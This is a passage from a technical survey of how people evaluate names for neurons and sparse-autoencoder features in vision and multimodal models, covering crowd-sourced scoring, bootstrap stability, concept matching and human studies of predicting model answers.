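Tests with generated pictures err in the opposite direction. A generated picture of a cat activates a pet neuron more than a random photograph does, so the name "cat" passes. Dogs also activate the neuron, but the test doesn't include them.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. A grade can pass even if it falls only slightly, and the tests assume correct labels for every input, which researchers rarely have for a new name.

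### Asking people about more than the top images

Asking people whether a name fits the top images is cheap because there are few images to check. To compute a correlation over all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, people have to judge whether the name fits each one, which would cost about $600 per name with three paid raters per image. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reduced the cost to $0.72 by estimating the correlation from 90 images with two raters each.

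They sampled the 90 images unevenly because a rare concept might not appear at all in an even sample. They used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate how well the name fits each image, and preferred images where this estimate and the neuron's activation were both far from average. To correct for the uneven selection, they gave less weight to images that were more likely to be picked, so an image ten times as likely to be picked counted a tenth as much. This method needed about 30 times fewer ratings than even sampling to reach the same accuracy.

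The other obstacle was that raters gave the wrong answer 13% of the time. If 50 of 50,000 images show a lizard, one rater per image would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior probability that the image shows a lizard. If that prior is 1%, two raters who both say yes raise the probability to only 31%. If SigLIP's estimate sets the prior at 50%, they raise it to 98%.

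They used these methods to compare five ways of naming neurons, on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The first two columns of results use the same 1% prior for every image, so SigLIP's guesses affect only which images people saw. The last column also includes results that use SigLIP's guesses as the prior.

| Naming method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | Average of all results |
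|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.151 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 | 0.120 |

Linear Explanations chooses a name from a fixed list to fit all of a neuron's activations. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect use language models, which can write any description, but rely mainly on the images that activate the neuron most. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this reliance made the names too specific. Even the best method had an average score below 0.2, so most names described only a small part of what their neurons did.

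The ranking somewhat favours Linear Explanations, because the version compared here chose its names with SigLIP, which also supplied the prior for half of the results. Without SigLIP's prior, Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect on the vision transformer shrinks from 0.052 to 0.028, and each figure has a standard error of nearly 0.02.

Most of the methods also drew their names from the same 50,000 images that the raters later judged. The study therefore tested the names on weaker activations, but mostly not on new images. Oikarinen's other study recommends using separate images for naming and testing.

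### A set of names instead of one

A name may also depend on which images are in the probing dataset. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives an example in which CLIP-Dissect named a neuron "merchandising" when it used 100 images and "signage" when it used 50,000.

They measure this dependence with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method. From a probing dataset of, say, 10,000 images, they draw 10,000 at random, putting each image back after drawing it, so some images appear several times in the new dataset and others not at all. They repeat this 100 times, name the neuron from each new dataset, and count how often each name occurs. They then build a set of possible names, adding the most frequent first, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

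The number of names needed to cover most runs varies a lot. On ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's most frequent name came up in 67% of runs on average. The figure was 79% for Network Dissection, an older method that compares a neuron's active regions with outlines drawn by people. On ConvNeXt, a newer image classifier, the figures were 54% for CLIP-Dissect and 28% for Network Dissection, and it took an average of 5.6 and 7.0 names, respectively, to cover 90% of the runs.

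Yan and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right name. They assume that the images are independent random draws from the population of interest, that the right name is on the list of candidates, and that its true score exceeds every other candidate's by some margin Δ. The bound depends on p, the probability that a single run picks a wrong name. For overlap, their formulas give

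p ≤ 2C · exp(−mΔ²/2)

where C is the number of candidates and m is the number of images that either fit the name or activate the neuron. With 1,198 candidates, the size of one list they used, and m = 1,000, the right name has to lead by 0.15 to bring p down to 5%. With m = 100, it has to lead by 0.46. Few names will lead by so much when the list also contains near-synonyms or broader terms. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the choice between names is difficult.

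The proof also assumes that each of the 100 runs used fresh images, but all of them draw on the same probing dataset and share its peculiarities. If every lamp in the dataset stands on a wooden table, the same is true in all 100 versions, and a neuron that responds to wooden tables may be called "lamp" every time. The bootstrap would not have exposed the problem with BERT's neuron 221 either, because resampling questions from Quora never produces sentences from novels. A narrow set of names shows that the probing dataset was large enough, but testing whether it was varied enough requires a second dataset.

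### Testing features against annotated concepts

Klotz and colleagues search sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP and DINOv2 for features that match each annotated concept. The concepts are 312 bird attributes, such as belly pattern, and 80 kinds of everyday object.

An autoencoder may split a concept among several features, so the method allows a group of features to match it. It first picks the feature that fits the concept best, weighting precision more than recall. It then sets aside the images that this feature covers and picks the feature that best fits the rest. The group counts as active if any of its members is active. The search ends when another feature would not improve the group's F1 score, or when the group reaches a maximum size, which was three in the main experiments.

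Suppose 100 photographs show a striped belly. One feature is active on 60 of them and on five other photographs, which gives an F1 of 0.73. A second feature is active on 30 of the remaining 40 and on ten other photographs. Counting a photograph as a match when either feature is active raises the F1 to 0.88. In the study, groups of features consistently matched concepts better than single features did.

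A feature may match "striped belly" only because it responds to reeds, where striped birds tend to sit. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In 2,933 pairs, a bird's attribute changes, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one. In 2,534 others, an object such as an umbrella is removed from a scene. If the matches are genuine, changing a solid breast to a spotted one should switch on the features for "spotted breast" and switch off those for "solid breast". The response score is the average change in the features for the added attribute minus the average change in those for the removed one. When nothing is added, the score uses only the second term.

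#### Untrained autoencoders as a baseline

Klotz and colleagues computed the same scores for an autoencoder with random weights and for random activations. The matching score was clearly lower for both than for trained autoencoders, and the response score fell almost to zero, but the average monosemanticity score barely changed on either set of images. The monosemanticity score was designed for single features, as they acknowledge, and these results suggest that its average is poor evidence that an autoencoder has learned anything.

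Larger untrained autoencoders also matched concepts better. With 4,096 random features to choose from, some will fit "striped belly" fairly well by chance. Klotz and colleagues subtracted this chance score before comparing autoencoders of different sizes.

#### Larger dictionaries

Even after the subtraction, autoencoders with more features did not always learn better ones. In TopK autoencoders for birds, matching improved up to 2,048 features, but the response to edited pictures peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. For everyday objects, matching improved with size in all four types of autoencoder, while the response eventually declined in three of them. In the fourth, which learns several nested dictionaries, the response improved up to 2,048 features but was lower overall. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

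They attribute this to large dictionaries containing features that correlate with a concept without representing it. The limit of three features per group may also contribute. If a large autoencoder spreads "spotted breast" over ten features, the seven outside the group may respond to the edit without raising the score. The edited pictures are also imperfect, since people rejected about 11% of a sample of bird pairs that an automatic filter had accepted.

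The method can only find concepts that somebody has annotated. If nobody had marked reeds, a feature for reeds would go unmatched even if its meaning were clear.

### Names from images and names from text

In a multimodal model, the same feature can respond to both images and text, and a name drawn from one may not fit the other. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) examined CLIP's output features in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*. One feature's top images showed blue water, while its top texts were about snow and winter. Another feature's top texts expressed strong emotion, with words such as "terrifying" and many exclamation marks, but its top images had no visible pattern.

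"Blue water" is thus a reasonable name for the first feature only when the input is an image. The feature may represent a broader concept, such as cold or blueness, but nobody would infer that concept from the images alone.

Yan and colleagues measure how strongly a feature responds to images compared with captions. For each of about 10,000 captioned images, they divide the size of the feature's value for the image by the sum of its sizes for the image and the caption, then average these ratios. For example, a feature with a value of 0.6 for the image and 0.2 for the caption has a ratio of 0.75. They call a feature image-dominant if its average ratio is well above the average for all features, and text-dominant if it is well below.

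One check on these categories was to delete features and measure how well a simple classifier could still sort images and texts. Deleting the 426 image-dominant features lowered accuracy on images from 77.6% to 75.0%, compared with 75.7% after deleting 426 random features. Deleting the 554 text-dominant features lowered accuracy on text from 71.3% to 68.3%, compared with 69.3% for random ones. Both drops were larger than those from random deletion, as expected, but only slightly. Either the categories are rough or most of the information is present in both groups.

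*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* compares names based on images with names based on text, for autoencoder features in the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. One model describes the image regions that activate a feature. A language model then writes one name from these descriptions and another from the pieces of text that activate the feature, and judges whether the two names agree. In one layer, the share of features with consistent names rose by 4.3% when the autoencoder's training encouraged each feature to cover a connected region of the image. The training change applied only to image patches, so making the features clearer on images apparently made them clearer on text as well.

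The texts in this study were captions that a model wrote for the images. Captions mostly repeat what is visible, so they make agreement easier than questions would. For example, the question "What is the counter made of?" mentions a counter but not granite, and a feature that responds to the request for a material has no counterpart in the photograph.

One could adapt Klotz and colleagues' method to a model like LXMERT by changing one modality at a time. If z₅ responds to questions about material, it should fall when the question about the same kitchen becomes "What is on the counter?" It should stay high when the photograph shows a shirt and the question is "What is the shirt made of?" The invented feature for large household surfaces would stay high in the first case and fall in the second. VQA 2.0 already pairs most questions with two similar images, which provides the half of the test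 that changes the image.

### Does a retrained autoencoder find the same features?

Everyone who studies the same copy of LXMERT has the same decision-level features to name. An autoencoder's features, however, also depend on the random weights from which its training starts. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) summarises previous studies as finding that many features have no close counterpart in a second autoencoder trained on the same activations.

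Those studies compared the directions of features. But two features with the same direction may be active on different parts of an image. Li therefore compared what happens to the model's output when one removes a feature. For each of three combinations of vision model, layer and dictionary size, Li trained five autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and paired each feature with its closest counterpart in another autoencoder. If removing the first feature changes the output by δ and removing its counterpart changes it by δ′, the error is

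Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over a set of images. Li counted an error of up to 0.25 as a success. A counterpart whose removal has the same effect at half the strength would just qualify.

Between 12% and 70% of the pairs succeeded, depending on the combination. None succeeded when the second autoencoder had random directions or when Li shuffled the pairs, so the successes were not due to chance. But in the worst combination, removing the counterpart had a clearly different effect for seven out of eight features. Li could not tell whether successful pairs kept the same name, because the annotated objects matched too few features.

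A feature that does not recur can still be useful. Suppose one autoencoder has separate features for granite counters and piano lids, while another has a single feature for dark, glossy surfaces. These features cannot be paired one to one, because removing the single feature affects both counters and pianos. Yet all three names may be accurate, and a person could predict the model's answers from either set. A name's accuracy depends on how its own feature behaves on new inputs, which researchers can measure without retraining anything. There is also some evidence that groups of features are more stable than single ones. Li cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the space spanned by several features can recur even when the individual features do not.

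Claims about the model itself are harder to defend. The first autoencoder would suggest that the model has a concept of granite counters, and the second that it has only a concept of dark, glossy surfaces. If the features change with the autoencoder's random starting weights, finding a feature for granite counters is not enough to show that the model treats them as a separate category.

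## Can people predict a model's answers from its features?

People predict a model's answers better when they see what activates its most important features, but how much better is uncertain. Most of the evidence comes from three experiments published between 2018 and 2022. Participants saw heatmaps in one experiment, pictures of features in another, and the MultiViz display in the third. None of the experiments showed them a written concept name.

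### Heatmaps and practice

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues studied a model that answers questions about photographs by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. They recruited 280 paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker was given one question, such as "What time is it?" or "What color is the umbrella?", and made predictions about the model's answers to it for 100 photographs. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Others predicted its exact answer, which they picked from a searchable list of all 1,000.

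For the harder task, the researchers paired questions and photographs at random, so most pairs made little sense. A question might be about an umbrella when there was none in the photograph. The model answered anyway, often in a predictable way. When asked about the colour of the grass in a picture without grass, it tended to answer with the dominant colour in the scene. Workers would therefore have done poorly if they had simply looked for the correct answer.

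For the first 50 photographs, some workers saw the model's actual answer after each prediction. The scores come from the other 50, for which no workers saw the answers.

| Strategy or group | Exact answers predicted |
|---|---|
| Random choice from the list | 0.1% |
| Always "no", the model's most common answer | 13.4% |
| Workers without feedback | 21.27% |
| The most common answer to each question | 31.43% |
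| Workers with feedback | 51.11% |

Workers must have learned more from feedback than the most common answer to their question, because always guessing that answer would have given them an accuracy of only 31.43%. They learned what sort of answer to expect, such as "daytime" instead of a clock time. They also learned to connect answers with what was in the photographs. One worker noticed that the model answered "noon" or "morning" when the photograph showed food.

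None of the three kinds of explanation that Chandrasekaran's team tried made a statistically significant difference to how well workers predicted the model's answers, with or without feedback. The explanations were a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves), attention maps over the photograph and the question, and Grad-CAM, a heatmap of the regions that support the model's top answer. They also made no significant difference when workers only had to predict whether the model would be right. Feedback did help on that task, raising workers' accuracy by about 13 points from 62.66%. Always guessing "right" would have scored 58.29%.

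The study could have missed a benefit of a few points, since the 280 workers were spread over two tasks and many combinations of feedback and explanation, but it would probably have detected a benefit as large as that of feedback.

Part of the reason may be that some explanations contained little information. The researchers also trained programs to predict the model's failures. A program that used the top five confidence values reached 61.43%, hardly better than always guessing that the model would be right, so the bar chart contained little useful information. A program that used the question and the Grad-CAM heatmap reached 73.14%, compared with 65% for one that used the question and ordinary image features. This suggests the heatmaps contained useful information, but the program had many more examples to learn from than the workers did. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves,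 they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

### Five features and an unnamed class

Wong and colleagues tested features instead of heatmaps in 2021, as part of their work on sparse decision layers. Their model classified photographs and took no text. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw five features that the decision layer used for one class and the features' weights, but not the name of the class. For each feature, they saw an artificial image that strongly activates it and the most important regions of photographs that activate it.

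The workers then chose which of three new photographs best matched the class. The correct choice was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that class, even if it belonged to another class. For the class "quill", the features in the sparse layer seemed to respond to a feather-like texture and to a glass bottle in the background. A worker who recognised these could pick a photograph of a feather beside an ink bottle without thinking of the word "quill".

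Workers chose correctly in 63.02% of tasks with features from a sparse layer and in 35.61% with features from the original dense layer. Random choice would give 33.33%. With 1,000 tasks, each result has a margin of error of about three points, so the difference between the layers is far too large to be due to chance.

The workers didn't know the class, so they could not rely on their knowledge of what a quill looks like. This makes the study a cleaner test of features than most. But it doesn't show that a sparse layer's features are easier to understand. A sparse layer uses few features for a class, so five are a sizeable share of them, but five are a tiny share of those a dense layer uses. A worker could understand all five features from a dense layer perfectly and still not know enough to choose.

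The task also didn't require anyone to put a feature into words. Workers could compare textures and shapes by eye, and many probably did.

### The MultiViz prediction study

In 2022, Liang and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on multimodal models. Their participants predicted LXMERT's answers to questions from VQA 2.0 and two other models' outputs for film genre and speakers' sentiment. Each condition had three participants, who each made predictions for 20 inputs. They had the same kind of technical background as the volunteers in the naming study.

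For LXMERT, the researchers picked questions at random, excluding yes/no questions and those with rare answers. The answer sheet listed 22 questions, including two for practice. Twenty of the 22 had four options and the rest had two, so random guessing would be right about 27% of the time. Nine questions had numbers as options and five had colours. Film genre had ten options and sentiment had two, so chance was 10% and 50% respectively.

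In the main experiment, the first group saw only highlights on the parts of the input that contributed to the model's answer. Each later group saw everything the previous group saw, plus one more kind of information. The second group also saw the cross-modal interactions behind the answer, the third saw what activated the answer's five top-weighted features in the current input ("features here"), the fourth saw the three top-activating examples for each feature, and the fifth saw the features' weights.

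The experiment did not use the names from the naming study, and participants did not see any other concept names. They may have thought "this one is about stone" while looking at the examples, but nobody asked them to name the features. The experiment therefore tests whether people can predict a model's answers from its features, but not whether they can do so from the features' names.

The table gives the percentage of predictions that matched the model's answer. The figure in brackets is Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how much the three people in a group agreed in their predictions.

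| Components shown | LXMERT | Film genre | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 55.0% (0.39) | 50.0% (0.34) | 71.7% (0.39) |
| + interactions | 65.0% (0.50) | 53.7% (0.51) | 76.7% (0.45) |
| + features here | 61.7% (0.57) | 56.7% (0.59) | 78.3% (0.42) |
| + examples | 71.7% (0.61) | 61.7% (0.43) | 100% (1.00) |
| + weights (full display) | 81.7% (0.86) | 65.0% (0.60) | 100% (1.00) |
| Only features here and weights | 51.7% (0.40) | | |
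| Only examples and weights | 71.7% (0.53) | | |

(The 53.7% is probably a misprint for 53.3%, since 60 predictions can't produce it.)

Accuracy mostly rises from one condition to the next, and Liang and colleagues conclude that every component contributes. As components were added, participants also more often found the pages about features more useful than the page with the highlights and interactions. They preferred the feature pages for 31.7% of the questions before the examples were added, 61.7% afterwards, and 80.0% with the weights as well.

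### How certain is the gain from the weights?

For LXMERT, people predicted 49 of 60 answers correctly (81.7%) with the full display and 43 of 60 (71.7%) with the display without weights. Simple 95% intervals are about 70% to 89% and 59% to 81%, respectively, and the interval for the difference is about −5 to 25 points. The higher score with weights seems to show that people predict better when they know how much each feature counts, but the data are also compatible with no benefit.

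These intervals assume that the 60 predictions are independent, but they aren't, because someone who misunderstands the display will probably misunderstand it on many questions. It is therefore better to compare people's scores than individual predictions. Every score is a multiple of 5%, so the published averages and standard deviations are enough to work out each person's score. The three people scored 80%, 80% and 85% with the full display, and 55%, 75% and 85% without the weights.

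Most of the ten-point gap therefore comes from one person who scored badly. The best scorer without the weights did as well as the best scorer with them. If the weights made no difference, all 20 ways of splitting the six scores into two groups of three would be equally likely. In five of them, the group with the weights would do at least as well as it actually did, so a result this good would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

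People in the same group also tended to make the same mistakes. An alpha of 0.86 means that almost nine in ten pairs of predictions matched. If three people were each right about 82% of the time and made their mistakes independently, only about two thirds of the pairs would match. Evidently, some questions were hard for everyone, or the display led everyone to the same wrong answer. The 60 predictions may therefore be only slightly more informative than 20 independent ones. If so, the interval around 81.7% widens to about 60% to 93%. Hard questions matter less when comparing groups, since every group answered the same ones.

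Liang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 100 questions and obtained 80%, which is good evidence that the original 20 questions were not unusually easy. But they repeated it only with the full display, so we can't tell from this result whether the weights helped.

For film genres, the weights made even less difference. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 65.0%, which is two more correct predictions out of 60. For sentiment, the weights could not improve accuracy, since the group without them had predicted every answer correctly.

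### The examples made a clearer difference

Pooling the seven LXMERT conditions allows a larger comparison between people who saw examples and people who didn't. In the four conditions without examples, 12 people got 140 of 240 predictions right, or 58%. In the three with examples, nine people got 135 of 180 right, or 75%. Only one of the nine scored below 65%, compared with eight of the 12. The conditions also differed in other ways, and Liang and colleagues did not plan this comparison, but the gap is much harder to attribute to one unlucky participant.

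The two reduced displays fit this pattern. A weight is of little use to people who can't tell what the feature responds to. People who saw the weights and the examples, but not the highlights or the interactions for the answer, scored 71.7%. People who saw the weights and what activated each feature in the current input, but no examples, scored only 51.7%, slightly below those who saw only highlights.

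The examples also made the biggest difference in the naming study. They probably help people predict better by helping them understand the features. However, results from the sentiment task suggest that the examples may simply have revealed the answer. The three people who also saw the examples all had perfect scores, while a separate group of three in the previous condition averaged 78.3%.

There is also good evidence that the full display was better than highlights alone. All three people who saw only highlights scored 55%, while everyone with the full display scored at least 80%. If the display had made no difference, the chance of the three highest scores all falling in the full-display group would have been 1 in 20, the lowest possible with three people per group. There was no group without an explanation, so it is unclear how much better either group did than people guessing without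 one.

### Why the studies disagree

Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no benefit from explanations, while Liang and colleagues found a substantial one, although both studied models that answer questions about photographs. The results probably differ partly because the studies used different kinds of explanation. The heatmaps that Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested in 2018 only concerned the input for which the worker was predicting the model's answer. A heatmap might show that an umbrella in the photograph mattered, but not whether the model would call it red or pink, or what the model would have answered for a different umbrella.

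Information about other inputs helped most in both studies. In 2018 this information came from feedback on 50 photographs, and in 2022 from the examples for each feature. Wong and colleagues' features also came with regions from other photographs. When Liang and colleagues added only what activated the features in the current input, accuracy went from 65.0% to 61.7%, so this component did not visibly help either.

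The participants were also very different. Mechanical Turk workers needed no technical knowledge and spent about 25 minutes on 100 exact-answer predictions, or 15 seconds each. The MultiViz participants knew some machine learning, and an instructor taught them how to read each part of the display. The main experiments took 35 hours in total, or more than two minutes per prediction. A worker with 15 seconds might learn nothing from five features with three examples each.

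Finally, the tasks differed in difficulty. Choosing from 1,000 answers is much harder than choosing from four, especially when the question has nothing to do with the photograph. The MultiViz questions were about their photographs, so people could often match LXMERT by answering correctly. But MultiViz participants never found out whether their predictions were right, so they had only the display to learn from. Feedback might have taught them much of what they learned from the examples.

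*The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the task matters. Participants ranked four types of question (about actions, objects, attributes and counts) by how well a model handled them. Everyone saw the model's top five answers and their probabilities, and half also saw attention maps similar to those that had not helped two years earlier. The experiment had ten people per group and used two models.

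For the newer model, the correlation between people's final rankings and the model's real strengths was 0.92 with attention maps and 0.61 without. For the older one, it was 0.81 with and 0.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Attention maps may therefore help people judge what a model is generally good at, even if they don't help predict a particular answer. For example, someone who has learned only that the newer model is bad at counting still won't know whether it will answer "2" or "3". The large gain for the newer model also partly reflects a weak comparison group, which did worse than the one for the older model.

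### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

Studies with people are slow and hard to scale, as Poché and colleagues point out, and recent studies have often used language models instead of people. The human studies since 2025 mostly test explanations other than named features.

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge whether current vision-language models, including GPT-4o, had answered questions about photographs correctly. Like a blind user, the people could not see the photographs. They saw the model's answer and its explanation, which can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong. In one example, a model said a photograph was taken at noon, citing the shadows and a clock on a building, but it didn't mention the time on the clock. The correct answer was "afternoon".

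The researchers added a score for the quality of each explanation. GPT-4o turned the explanation into yes/no questions about visible details and checked them against the photograph. A separate program measured how strongly the explanation supported the model's answer compared with the alternatives. The final score was the product of the two results. Showing it to people raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points.

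This study involved no features, so it didn't test their names. People predicted only whether the model's answer was right, not what it was. The improvement also doesn't show that they understood the model better, because part of the score came from a second model that had access to the photograph.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested how well people could predict language models' actual answers, though without images. Participants saw a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered question. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" They predicted once without GPT-4's explanation and once with it. The study used 50 questions with seven altered versions each, and random guessing would be right half the time.

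The explanations improved people's predictions. They also helped language models doing the same task, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted better without them. This gives some reason to hope that feature names would help people too. But GPT-4 wrote these explanations itself, and they need not correspond to any features that researchers could find in it.

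*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) reports an experiment on bird photographs that stays closer to a model's internal calculation. It compared four ways of explaining image classifiers. The paper's own classifier, IsoPartFormer, divides the bird into parts, computes the evidence from each part or pair of parts separately, and adds it up. For each photograph, participants saw four explanations, one for each of four possible species, without the species' names. Thirty-three people each judged three photographs per method, for 99 trials per method.

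The instruction was to pick the explanation that belonged to the true species, but the researchers also counted how often people picked the species that the model had predicted:

| Explanation | Picked the true species | Picked the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% |
| ProtoViT (matches image patches with patches from training images) | 39.4% | 46.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% |
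| PDiscoFormer (finds parts and shows a heatmap) | 25.3% | 33.3% |

Random choice would give 25% in both columns. The classifiers were wrong in about half of the trials. According to the published percentages, when IsoPartFormer was wrong, people picked its wrong species 23 times out of 50 and the true species 15 times. Its explanations gave people a fair idea of what the model would predict, even though they were trying to find the correct answer. People might have matched the model more often if they had been asked to predict its answers.

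Tomczyk and colleagues calculated their intervals by drawing whole participants at random, with replacement, to account for the relationship between one person's answers. This method would suit other prediction studies, though it would be of little use for the MultiViz data, because three people per group are not enough to resample. For picking the true species, the interval was 33% to 53% for IsoPartFormer and 31% to 49% for Grad-CAM, so even 33 people were too few to tell the two apart. Participants saw coloured parts and percentages but no words for what a part represented.

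*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) has a design closer to what a test of names would need. It used text classifiers for beer reviews and news articles, with 20 texts from each. Participants first classified the texts themselves, then saw how much each of several concepts contributed to the classifier's decision and predicted its output. The researchers chose texts on which the classifiers were right 80% to 90% of the time, so a person who classified every text correctly would already match the classifier on most of them, leaving little room for the concepts to help.

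Among studies in which people name features, the one by Chiaburu and colleagues comes closest to testing this. Its 16 participants named the "branches" and "water" features, but then predicted the features' activations, not a model's answers. When they recognised water in a new photograph, they may have relied as much on their memory of the images they had seen as on the word they had written. To find out what the name itself contributes, researchers would have to give it to people who have never seen the examples.

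## Did the concepts produce the correct predictions?

A person can predict a model's answer correctly without learning anything from its features. They may answer the question themselves, or the explanation may reveal the answer.

Suppose a photograph shows a white fridge and the question is "What colour is the fridge?" Almost everyone will predict that the model answers "white", and they will usually be right, whether the display beside the photograph contains the right features, the wrong ones or none. They can predict the model's answer by answering the question themselves, which researchers call a task-solving shortcut. It fails mainly when the model is wrong.

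Leakage can produce correct predictions even when the model's answer is wrong. Suppose the model answers "granite" for a wooden counter. The display contains other photographs that activate the features behind this answer, and most of them happen to show granite counters. A person who finds "granite" among the options will pick it without knowing why the model mistook the wood for stone. Someone who understood the features would know that dark, glossy surfaces raise the score of "granite", and would expect the model to make the same mistake about the lid of a black piano.

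### What the MultiViz participants could see

Both shortcuts were open to the participants in the MultiViz prediction study. They saw the photograph and the question, with the highlights drawn on top, so they could work out the correct answer. (The toolkit's public web page also displays the correct answer and the model's answer, but Liang and colleagues used modified versions of it for their studies.)

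The study had no group without explanations, but we can roughly estimate how one would have scored. LXMERT's overall accuracy is 72.5%, and it probably did worse on the study's questions, because these excluded yes/no questions, which even a guess gets right half the time. Someone who ignored the display and tried to answer each question correctly would therefore have scored about 70% or less, unless they shared some of LXMERT's mistakes. People with the full display averaged 81.7%, so simply answering the questions could account for most of their correct predictions, but probably not all.

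Two other points support the authors' case. Liang and colleagues report that people could predict LXMERT's answers when it was wrong as well as when it was right, although they give no separate figures. Scores also mostly rose as the researchers added components to the display. All groups saw the same photographs and questions, so participants' ability to answer the questions themselves cannot alone explain why they predicted so much better with the full display than with highlights.

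Leakage could explain the correct predictions, though, because the toolkit used the model's answer to choose what to display. If LXMERT answered "granite", participants saw the features with the largest weights for "granite" and those features' top examples. These examples are likely to include granite, because a feature with a large weight for "granite" is useful to the model only if it tends to be high when the answer is "granite". The features for "wood" did not appear unless they also had large weights for "granite". A participant could therefore pick whichever of the four options had most in common with the examples, without considering what any feature responds to.

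This is very easy when there are only two possible answers. In the sentiment task, the features for "positive" probably had cheerful speakers among their top examples, and those for "negative" had unhappy ones. That would explain why everyone who saw the examples had a perfect score. If they had just solved the task themselves, they would have had perfect scores only if the model had judged all 20 speakers as a person would.

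This doesn't prove that the examples leaked the answers. The features contribute to the answer, so a person who infers "granite" from them has used information about the model. But the study doesn't show whether people understood the features or matched pictures to options. Showing the top features for all four options would have removed the clue, because the display would have been the same whatever LXMERT answered. The bird study by Tomczyk and colleagues similarly gave people one explanation for each of four species.

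Highlights can also leak the correct label. *Don't be fooled* (2023) examines attribution methods that compute scores for one class. If such a method has access to the correct label, its scores can predict the label better than the complete input does, because the method hides whatever supports the other classes. A method that uses the model's predicted class does not leak the correct label on average, but it can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is.

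Using the predicted class doesn't solve the problem for output simulation, because that class is what people have to guess. If a counter is glossy at one end and has visible grain at the other, highlights for "granite" may mark only the glossy end, while highlights for "wood" would mark the grain.

### Controls for shortcuts and leaks

Subtracting the score of a no-explanation baseline corrects for task solving but not for leakage, because an explanation that gives away the answer also raises the score above the baseline.

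Testing on more of the model's mistakes makes task solving less profitable. If the model answers a share p of the inputs correctly, the score is

score = p · c + (1 − p) · e

where c is the share of the model's correct answers that a person predicts, and e is the share of its wrong answers. Someone who always gives the correct answer has c = 1 and e = 0, so their score is p. On a test set where the model is right 90% of the time, they score 0.9 and leave almost no room for an explanation to help. If half of the inputs are mistakes, they score 0.5. Reporting e separately would be even more informative, and the MultiViz study could have done so with the data it already had.

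To deal with leakage, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, score leaking and non-leaking explanations separately. Their simulator is a language model. It first tries to predict the answer from the explanation alone, without the input, and if it succeeds, the explanation counts as leaking. For each of the two groups, the researchers then compute how much the explanation adds to the input:

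gain = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input only

The final score is the average of the two gains, however many explanations each group contains. In this invented example, 80 of 100 explanations leak:

| Explanations | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 leaking | 48 (60%) | 76 (95%) | 35 points |
| 20 not leaking | 12 (60%) | 11 (55%) | −5 points |
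| All 100 | 60 (60%) | 87 (87%) | 27 points |

The overall gain of 27 points comes entirely from explanations that give away the answer. The gain is 35 points with those explanations and −5 points with the others, so the adjusted score, which averages the two, is 15 points.

Hase and colleagues keep explanations that leak the model's answer, with good reason, since an accurate account of why a model answered "granite" will often let a reader guess "granite". The same check for leaks would work for MultiViz. People would see the features and their examples without the kitchen photograph or the question, and the test would be whether they still pick the model's answer from the four options.

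Another remedy is to remove the answer from the explanation. He and colleagues do this when scoring how well a vision-language model's written explanation supports its answer. They mask every mention of any answer option, combine the question with each option to form a statement, and use a program to estimate how strongly the masked text implies each statement. In the example where the model wrongly answered "noon", the estimates were 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and 0.01 for morning, so noon's share of the total was 0.57. An older measure based on the work of Hase and colleagues, which does not compare the alternatives, gave the same explanation a score of 0.98.

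Masking a word does not remove its meaning if the surrounding text describes it. With "noon" masked, the explanation still described it as the time when the sun is at its highest point, so anyone could infer the missing word. Similarly, hiding the feature name "granite" would achieve little if the next name on the list were "speckled stone".

### ConSim: language models predict text classifiers

The most systematic studies of these problems have used text classifiers, and language models in place of people. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compares methods of finding concepts inside a classifier. The classifiers sorted film reviews and tweets by sentiment or emotion, and short biographies by occupation.

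The concepts were directions in the penultimate layer, which the researchers found using five methods, including sparse autoencoders. For comparison, they also used the layer's unmodified neurons. They described most concepts by the five words that activated them most. A concept's importance for a prediction was its activation multiplied by its effect on the output.

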